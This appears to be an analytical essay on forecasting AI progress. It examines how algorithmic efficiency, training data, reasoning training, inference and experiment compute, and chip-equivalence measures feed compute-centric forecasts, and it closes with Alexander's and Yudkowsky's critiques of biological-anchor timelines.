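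The rate a forecaster should use depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year in arguing that people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. The catch-up rate is the right one for that argument. The compute needed falls a thousandfold in a little over six years at 3-fold a year, and in about 20 months at 60-fold.

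Genewein and colleagues chose 3-fold as a conservative figure for growth at the frontier, although they also cite an estimate of about 6-fold for modern models. Using 6-fold would double their yearly growth in effective compute and make the total after ten years about a thousand times larger.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reported in October that estimates of the rate of efficiency progress still differed by an order of magnitude. In his model of whether AI research could become self-accelerating, uncertainty about this rate matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

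## What the measured efficiency gains consist of

The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train in roughly a decade. Their method estimates when the gain occurred but doesn't identify its causes. Critics of the compute-centric framing have long objected that "algorithmic progress" hides architecture changes and better data, for which the framing has no separate terms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Open Philanthropy funded, Gundlach and colleagues investigated architecture by rebuilding old methods and retraining them.

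### Savings that grow with the run

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match one improvement in method. A single number is enough only if the factor is the same for small and large runs, so Gundlach and colleagues use a function, f(C), instead. If the old method reaches some loss with C FLOP, the new method reaches it with C / f(C). For example, if f(C) is 2 at every scale, the improvement halves the compute every developer needs. The improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) rises with C, in which case it reduces compute the most for developers with the largest compute budgets.

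The researchers first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the effect on the compute it needed. Most components reduced compute by less than 2-fold. The separate gains, including the move from an LSTM (an older kind of network) to a transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the complete modern transformer reduced compute by only 7.9-fold. This is probably because the old components also worked well together, so putting them into a modern network one at a time has a larger combined effect on compute than replacing the whole set at once.

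The 7.9-fold saving applies at a fairly high loss. To reach a lower loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, Gundlach and colleagues found that tenfold more compute lowers the transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. A transformer with components from around 2017 improved almost as steeply as the modern one, so the later components mainly made it somewhat better at every size.

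The second scale-dependent change is Chinchilla rebalancing, a different way of dividing compute between parameters and training text. It replaces Kaplan and colleagues' advice with Hoffmann and colleagues'. The older advice puts too much of each increase in compute into parameters, so the waste grows with scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the switch reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures assume that developers had been following the older advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they were.

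For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, the gains since the LSTM are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total is calculated using logarithms. Two changes account for 88% of the total. A further factor of 6.5 would bring the total gain to 22,000-fold, and the researchers suggest that this factor may come from data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small improvements. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the decade might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would have delivered.

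### How one invention looks like steady progress

Suppose developers adopt a new architecture in 2020, when it cuts the compute needed for the largest training run 10-fold. Its advantage doubles with every 10-fold increase in compute, and the largest run grows 4-fold a year. By 2025 the largest run is about 1,000 times bigger, so the advantage has doubled three times, to 80-fold.

Nobody has invented anything since 2020, but anyone who compares each year's best model with the old architecture will record efficiency gains of about 52% a year. A comparison with the new architecture will show no progress. A developer whose training runs stayed the same size still has only the original 10-fold compute saving.

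Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result with their own fits. A series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts (sending each token through only part of the network) gains about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant 2-fold advantage when measured against ordinary transformers.

Steven Byrnes (2026) concluded in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind. A reader objected that the 2024 dataset contains many transformers of different sizes and dates, so the fit should have found no progress after the switch if later models with the same compute were no better. That is right in principle, but the largest models in the data also tend to be the latest, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since written in Epoch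 AI's newsletter that a large share of the measured gains may come from scaling up a few inventions.

### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from experiments on very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and, at 40 tokens per parameter, took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The run in the table uses about 65,000 times as much compute. Ho calls this a heroic extrapolation and points out that the way efficiency gains depend on scale might change at larger scales.

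Small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. With the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold if the gap between the two slopes were 25% narrower and 35,860-fold if it were 25% wider. The LSTM's slope is less certain than the transformer's because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

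Larger experiments support the general idea but find smaller effects. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer that gains layers during training. To match it, a standard transformer needs 1.55 times as much compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project 2.7 times at 10²⁵. They also trained one model with eight times the compute of any run in their fit, and its loss fell on the predicted curve. This is a useful check, but the projection to 10²⁵ FLOP assumes the curve holds at about 65,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

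Gundlach and colleagues may also have understated scale dependence by counting mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, so the estimates differ widely, though both are well above 2-fold.

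Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), tried to check the earlier experiments at a single scale, using results from the NanoGPT speedrun. In this contest, which began in 2024, programmers train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can, with the same data and the same eight chips. He reads the results as an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. That rate implies a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, whereas the earlier experiments predict 2.9-fold, so he thinks the earlier paper probably missed some innovations. Some of the contestants' tricks may also work only on small models.

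### The case that most progress is data progress

Both the experiments and the speedrun held the training data fixed. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, and that they should model compute, algorithms and data as separate terms.

Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he says has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which resemble what benchmarks test. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which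 nobody tests.

Millidge also points to spending on data. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from AI laboratories. Doctors and other experts write questions, answers and worked reasoning for these companies. Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence.

How much targeted data matters depends on how a study measures performance. The 2024 estimate used loss on fixed collections of text. Practice exam questions do little to help a model predict an encyclopedia article, but they help a lot on benchmarks, which most of the 2025 estimates used. Targeted data is therefore a weak explanation for the 22,000-fold gain and a much better one for the faster rates reported since.

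Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did much the same at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold.

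Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the separate compute savings, 12-fold and 3.7-fold, overstates the combined saving, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The product is 44-fold, while replacing both the recipe and the data of 2019 with those of 2025 reduced the compute needed only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

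The split may be different for frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they benefit more from careful data selection. Many recipe changes are meant to stop very large training runs from failing, and an experiment with small runs can't measure their value.

Other work confirms that the value of data selection changes with scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute and a large enough model, because filters discard text that a large model can still learn from. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, not filtering could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some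 2,000 times the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a milder version of the effect: in one dataset, the best share of text to retain rose from 3% to 10% as compute grew.

Gundlach partly disagrees with Millidge. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test using fewer than 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, while OpenAI had used roughly 100 billion. But OpenAI had trained on the same text many times, and Karpathy mostly used fresh text. Gundlach attributes a 2-fold to 4-fold gain to the quality of the data itself and the rest of the gain to using the data better. For specialised tests, such as hard mathematics, he finds Millidge's view more convincing.

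### The teacher's compute

Distillation and synthetic data also create an accounting problem, because the new model relies on compute already used to train another. DistilBERT, an early distilled model that Ho discusses in the newsletter, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, a 33-fold reduction. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT learned from. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, the first distilled model took 103 in total. If ten such models are distilled from BERT, each takes 13 units, including its share of BERT's training, and the gain is a little under 8-fold.

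Estimates of algorithmic progress normally count the compute used to train a distilled model but not the compute used for its teacher. This overstates what a given budget can achieve at the frontier, where the developer has to train both models. Ho and colleagues warn that distillation and synthetic data may have heavily influenced the relationship between compute and capability on which their 2025 estimate depends.

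Distillation doesn't account for all the fast estimates. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress, and he isn't convinced that the numbers add up.

### Byrnes's five categories

Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, tried to fit these findings together by sorting improvements into five categories:

- **The core learning algorithm**, including the architecture and the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters. Apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, he puts the gain since 2018 at roughly 10-fold or less.
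- **Methods for handling long texts**, which he considers very important but can't quantify.
- **Optimisations for particular hardware.** These have a ceiling, since no chip can exceed its own peak speed.
- **Better data**, including expert writing and distillation.
- **Changes that are hard to express as efficiency**, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning and the use of images.

One reader thought much of the last category did belong under efficiency, because a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. The reader also argued that the tasks developers use for reinforcement learning would have been useless before anyone invented a suitable training method. If so, no one can say how much of the gain came from the tasks and how much from the method.

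Gains in the hardware category are easy to count twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that this includes work to restore utilisation after a company buys more chips. For example, utilisation might drop from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another, and engineers might then bring it back up to 60%. The company may call that a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, but the figure for training compute already includes utilisation, so the gain would be counted twice.

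As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model that Karpathy can train for $73. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from the learning algorithm, 2.5-fold from optimisations and 8-fold from data. Excluding the hardware gain, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Excluding the data gain as well, it is 1.4-fold a year. He chose the factors to fit the total, and other combinations would fit too, so nanochat shows only that his account is possible.

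The most detailed reply gave utilisation figures of 30% to 55% for large training runs from 2019 to 2025, so optimisations of this kind could account for less than a 2-fold gain. The same reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A co-author answered that the study covers only the years up to the first half of 2023.

The reader also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute as two later families of models to reach the same score on one benchmark, with no obvious difference in algorithm. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. If the extra book text explains the difference, the example supports Millidge's view.

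### What 809 released models can show

Much of the evidence on efficiency still comes from models that companies have released. Mertens and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant, on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. For the same compute and developer, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives shared progress of 0.87 orders of magnitude, or about 7.5-fold. The remainder is specific to each model, and its spread gives the 41-fold difference in efficiency between models from the same developer.

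Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. Differences between the two individual models lowered the total by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B was relative to other Meta models. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is specific to individual models. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap between models from one developer grows to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

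A regression like this can show that the models trained with the most compute have had the highest scores, and that models trained with the same compute have had very different results. It can't show how GPT-4.5 would have scored if it had been trained with 2022 methods, because nobody trained that model. Whitfill's objection about selection applies here too. He recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or methods, or looking for outside events that changed a company's compute but not its methods.

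The split between compute and methods also depends heavily on the sample. For the 61 largest models from major developers, tenfold compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds and the last period adds 0.80, which converts to shared progress of about 51-fold. For all 122 models from major developers, shared progress is 2.2-fold. These estimates are imprecise, but the 7.5-fold estimate is clearly not settled. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute used during reasoning. Including these models lowers the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though compute remains the largest factor.

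### Whether the two factors still multiply

In the LSTM experiments, the efficiency gain from switching to transformers depends on the size of the training run. The slopes of the scaling curves imply that increasing a transformer's training compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing an LSTM's about 24-fold. The extra factor of 2.4 requires both the transformer and the larger run. This contradicts the usual assumption of forecasters who multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency, which is that either factor can change without the other.

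Studies classify this joint gain differently. The 2024 estimate attributes it to algorithms because it assumes the same slope for every architecture. Mertens and colleagues attribute it to compute because nearly all their models are transformers and already follow the steeper curve. Some of the disagreement over whether compute or algorithms matter more therefore comes from this difference in classification.

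The product is still a reasonable approximation when the reference method is recent and the range of scales is modest. Chen and colleagues project that raising compute more than 8,000-fold, from 1.2 × 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, increases the new design's advantage only 1.5-fold.

Assuming that compute and efficiency grow independently is much less safe in a forecast where compute growth changes. Suppose compute has grown 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, and compute growth then slows to 2-fold. If the two are independent, effective compute will grow 6-fold a year. If half of the efficiency gain, in orders of magnitude, came from making runs larger, that half will slow too, and effective compute will grow only about 4.4-fold a year. After ten years, a forecast that assumed independence would be too high by a factor of about 23.

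## Reasoning training, inference and experiments: uses of compute the original measure left out

Cotra's forecast counts the compute used in one final training run, and most later efficiency estimates do the same. This was a reasonable simplification while post-training was a small addition to pre-training and models answered without first working through a problem. Since late 2024, laboratories have put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, and more into inference, the calculation a model performs each time someone uses it. A large part of their compute goes to experiments that show which methods work but never become products.

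### What reasoning training adds

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it on examples of such reasoning and then improved it with reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much this training improved the model. They thought it had probably added less than 20% to the training compute of the underlying model, which they took to be GPT-4o.

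They converted scores into compute much as Epoch AI does for models whose training compute is secret, using an S-shaped curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. They then estimated how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9-fold. For Anthropic's Claude models, estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold.

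For the Claude estimate, Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Users can switch the newer model's extended thinking on or off, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally to the 10-fold gain, roughly 3.2-fold each. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much text as its predecessor even with thinking off, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

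The estimate rests on few models and may be too low. OpenAI's methods improved from one GPT model to the next, and the curve includes the resulting gains as if they came from compute. This makes scaling up look more effective than it was, and reasoning training less valuable by comparison.

A larger problem with using a single multiplier is that the gain depends on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times higher on competition mathematics than on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, including one that asks where a photograph was taken, reasoning made essentially no difference. They also concede that a very large gain may not correspond to any feasible pre-training run, because there isn't enough text for one many orders of magnitude bigger than Grok 4's. This lends some support to Byrnes, who doubts that reinforcement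 learning can be expressed as efficiency at all.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training compute to stay on that trend. Instead, GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025.

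Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in training compute to the returns to post-training. Before reasoning models, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In a rough illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With newer post-training techniques, a model that cost only $20 million to pre-train could reach the same overall performance with $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

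OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Larger models run more slowly through the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, so each experiment takes more time and compute. OpenAI would also have needed to design more good training tasks, which takes time. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI could finish a smaller model sooner, even with as much post-training as it could manage.

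The returns to reinforcement learning were high partly because so little compute had gone into it. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and took about a hundredth as much additional compute. One estimate put the growth of post-training compute at tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and the next tripling would double the compute used for the entire run. Epoch AI therefore thought in September 2025 that this growth could last little more than a year. It also thought GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, though a shortage of text or practice tasks could prevent this.

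GPT-5 was probably not cheaper to develop. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and the final training run is a small part of that.

### Two models with equal training compute

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same trained model with thinking on or off, so its training compute is the same in both modes. With thinking on, it generates 10 to 20 times as many tokens and does better on many tests.

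An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. Models A and B each have 100 billion parameters, and each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A answers in 1,000 tokens, while B first reasons at length and uses 15,000. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, ignoring the compute that grows with text length. Suppose the longer reasoning improves performance as much as 3.2 times the training compute would, as in the Claude estimate. Model C matches B's performance with short answers because its developer trained it with 3.2 times the compute and made it 1.8 times as large.

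| Model | Training FLOP | Tokens per answer | FLOP per answer | Training FLOP needed to match it with short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| B | 10²⁵ | 15,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

B performs better than A and about as well as C, but by training compute it ranks equal to A and well below C. A fourth model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that gives short answers would rank above B but perform worse. A legal threshold set in training compute would have the same problem.

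C took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP more to train than B but uses about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP less per answer, so its total compute, including training, falls below B's after roughly 8 billion answers. B is the better choice for someone who needs a few thousand very good answers.

Inference compute can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, ran 19 open models on five sets of mathematics and science problems and calculated the FLOP per question. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched others with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less compute in total. But accuracy levelled off on every set, and on the easier ones it did so at less than 10¹⁶ FLOP per question. Nearly all the models also used more compute on questions they got wrong than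 on those they got right, so high inference compute can mean that a model is stuck. Because the models differ in many other ways, the study is better evidence that accuracy levels off than of how much an extra token improves it.

### Experiments and the division of a laboratory's compute

Experiments affect capability indirectly. A laboratory tries ideas at small scale, tests whether the promising ones still work at larger scale, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. Davidson's equation includes the results as better software but leaves out the compute that produced them.

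Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish accounts when they listed their shares.

Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, since they can see what has worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share would fall to about 12%, though that figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes experiments for those models.

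These are shares of spending. The final run's share of actual FLOP is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs and after failures. Reinforcement learning also gets fewer FLOP per dollar than pre-training, because much of it consists of generating text, which uses chips less fully.

Figures for the larger split, between developing models and running them, come mostly from press reports:

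| Company and year | Research and training | Inference | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (plans) | $32 billion | most of the remaining $18 billion | about 64% |

Epoch AI derived the 2024 figures from documents OpenAI had shown to investors, and had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over. The figures leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's inference cost from a reported profit margin. The last row combines a training budget reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* with the total commitment of about $50 billion in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The two may not cover exactly the same costs.

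Inference is growing quickly in absolute terms. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

The final run uses such a small part of a company's compute that its size depends as much on how the company divides its compute as on how much it has. In 2024, OpenAI could have doubled the compute for its final runs without buying any chips, by raising their share of the total from about 10% to 20%. It would then have run fewer experiments, and whether AI progress can become self-reinforcing depends heavily on how much that slows research.

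### When one FLOP is unlike another

Adding up all this compute requires a common unit, and laboratories now use chips that differ in more than speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts chips into equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 based on their rated 8-bit operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100 and NVIDIA's GB200 as 2.53.

The conversion leaves out memory. To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters as well as multiply by them, and fetching is often the slower step. A chip that multiplies twice as fast but fetches no faster may generate tokens only slightly faster. Most AI chips fetch from separate high-bandwidth memory, but the chip designer Groq builds memory into the processor. Groq's chip would score zero on a measure of high-bandwidth memory, although it moves data many times faster than NVIDIA's B200.

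Chip makers have raised speeds partly by storing numbers in fewer bits, but a plain count of operations ignores this difference in precision and treats a 4-bit operation and a 64-bit one as equal. US export rules weight operations by their number of bits. Under that weighting, a program that uses 64 bits for values that would fit in 4 counts as doing 16 times as much work, without doing anything more useful.

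One proposal is to replace the single number with a separate model of each type of chip, covering its design, manufacture and deployment. There is already evidence that the differences between chips matter. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Counting operations therefore understated the growth in agent capacity by more than a third, measured in orders of magnitude.

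But separate models would take a lot of work to maintain, and they would need details of deployment that companies rarely publish. OpenAI said in 2018 that it followed compute because it is easy to quantify, and separate models would lose that advantage. The simple count is less misleading for pre-training than for inference, because chips spend more of their time multiplying during pre-training.

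### Whether total compute still tracks progress

Defenders of the framing can answer that forecasters need trends, which a rough total can show. Such a total does seem measurable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, based on the electrical power the company had disclosed, and 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000, but by either method the stock more than tripled in a year.

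Total compute has also tracked recent progress better than the compute used in final training runs. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release took less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5-fold a year would have raised that to 56 times. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* nevertheless finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. OpenAI's total computing power, measured in electricity, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025.

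Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds this acceleration on only three of its four measures. Those three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration, although it has little data from before the reasoning models. More compute of every kind went into AI over this period, but what laboratories used it for also seems to have mattered.

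Total compute can also grow because more people use the same models. OpenAI's cloud spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, while the part projected for research and development rose only 1.8-fold. Research and development compute is therefore better than total compute for forecasting capabilities, but outsiders know it less well.

Comparing companies requires more precise figures than measuring a trend. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but according to a leaked OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about 75% as much data-centre power as OpenAI at the end of the year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. If compute triples every year, Anthropic is about three months behind OpenAI by the power figure and more than nine months behind by the spending figure.

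## The assumption that new ideas only save compute

The software factor in Davidson's equation converts every new idea into FLOP, whichever kinds of compute a forecaster counts. This assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, a premise Davidson states in the summary of his report that Open Philanthropy published. On this premise, later ideas only lower the amount of compute needed.

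This assumption is weaker than it sounds, because Davidson adds in a footnote that the experts of 2020 get two to five years to experiment with their new compute before they design the training run. Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla result in 2022 and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, so perhaps those experts would have found both. The assumption fails only if AGI requires an idea that researchers with enormous amounts of compute would have missed for about five years. The footnote makes the assumption more plausible but harder to test, because nobody can observe what researchers in the early 2020s would have found with more compute.

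### Why the forecasts depend on it

A compute-centric forecast compares the effective compute of the largest training run with a fixed requirement. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls this requirement the most subjective factor in Cotra's model. Davidson's median estimate of it is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, which a developer could meet with 10³⁰ actual FLOP and methods a million times as efficient. If no amount of compute is enough with 2020 methods, there is no requirement to compare the training run with. The value of a new idea is then undefined too, because it is calculated by dividing the FLOP the old method needs by the FLOP the new one needs.

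Cotra and Davidson both allow for the premise being false. Davidson gives about a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity near the human level, in which more than ten years' worth of progress arrives in one step. Cotra gives a 10% chance that none of her anchors is enough. A commenter under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* takes this to mean that even 10⁷⁰ FLOP might fail with the ideas of 2020, because brute search can't find the right architecture or because suitable training data doesn't exist. In Cotra's forecast, a missing idea can only push transformative AI beyond this century.

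In one sense the assumption is almost impossible to deny. Scott Alexander pointed out in *Biological Anchors* in 2022 that a Go program could search every possible continuation of a game, given vastly more computation than exists. With enough computation, someone with no idea how to design a mind could rerun evolution. Any new idea then only reduces the computation needed to do something already possible.

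Alexander also illustrated how empty this can be with an imagined Victorian scientist, who notices that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth in the length of ships, and predicts space travel for the year when a ship is as long as the Moon is wide. With a little fudging, the answer is 2052, the same as Cotra's median. When told that he has overlooked rockets, the scientist answers that people could always stand such a ship on its end and climb it, so rockets are only more efficient. Some length of ship would be enough to reach space, but the trend in ship length doesn't indicate when anyone will invent a rocket. A useful forecast needs a requirement that present methods could plausibly meet at a scale developers might reach.

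### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known attack on the premise came in December 2021 from Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote it as a dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters, including an imaginary Open Philanthropy, but the argument can be set out as three premises:

- People have forecast AI from biological quantities before, and failed even when their hardware figures were right.
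- Evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needed says little about the amount the other will need.
- The date depends on what researchers know, and nobody can graph that knowledge or say how much compute each level of it requires.

He concludes that a forecaster should throw the calculation away, and that wide error bars can't rescue it.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010 and took that as the date for strong AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing anything like human-level AI. In the mid-2000s, someone else put evolution's computation at around 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AI was far away. Yudkowsky considered that figure predictably too high, because rerunning evolution is how someone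 would build AI with no understanding of minds. He thinks Cotra corrected her predecessors' choice of biological quantity but repeated their mistake of using such a quantity to predict when AI would arrive.

A few failed forecasts are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky accepts that an old error doesn't refute a new argument. He relies more on a comparison with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they would find predictions based on comparing computation equally absurd if they knew as much about how brains and chips compute.

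He does describe a difference in speed. A neuron typically fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in a long, fast sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally possible. He is therefore confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain does, though he says he knows much less about when anyone will manage it.

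Yudkowsky argues that ideas can't be measured in FLOP by applying Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress to the past. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with the techniques of 2006 should then have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He doesn't believe this. In 2006, networks with many layers didn't train properly, and researchers had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. The 2007 winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models because a single larger one wouldn't have done better.

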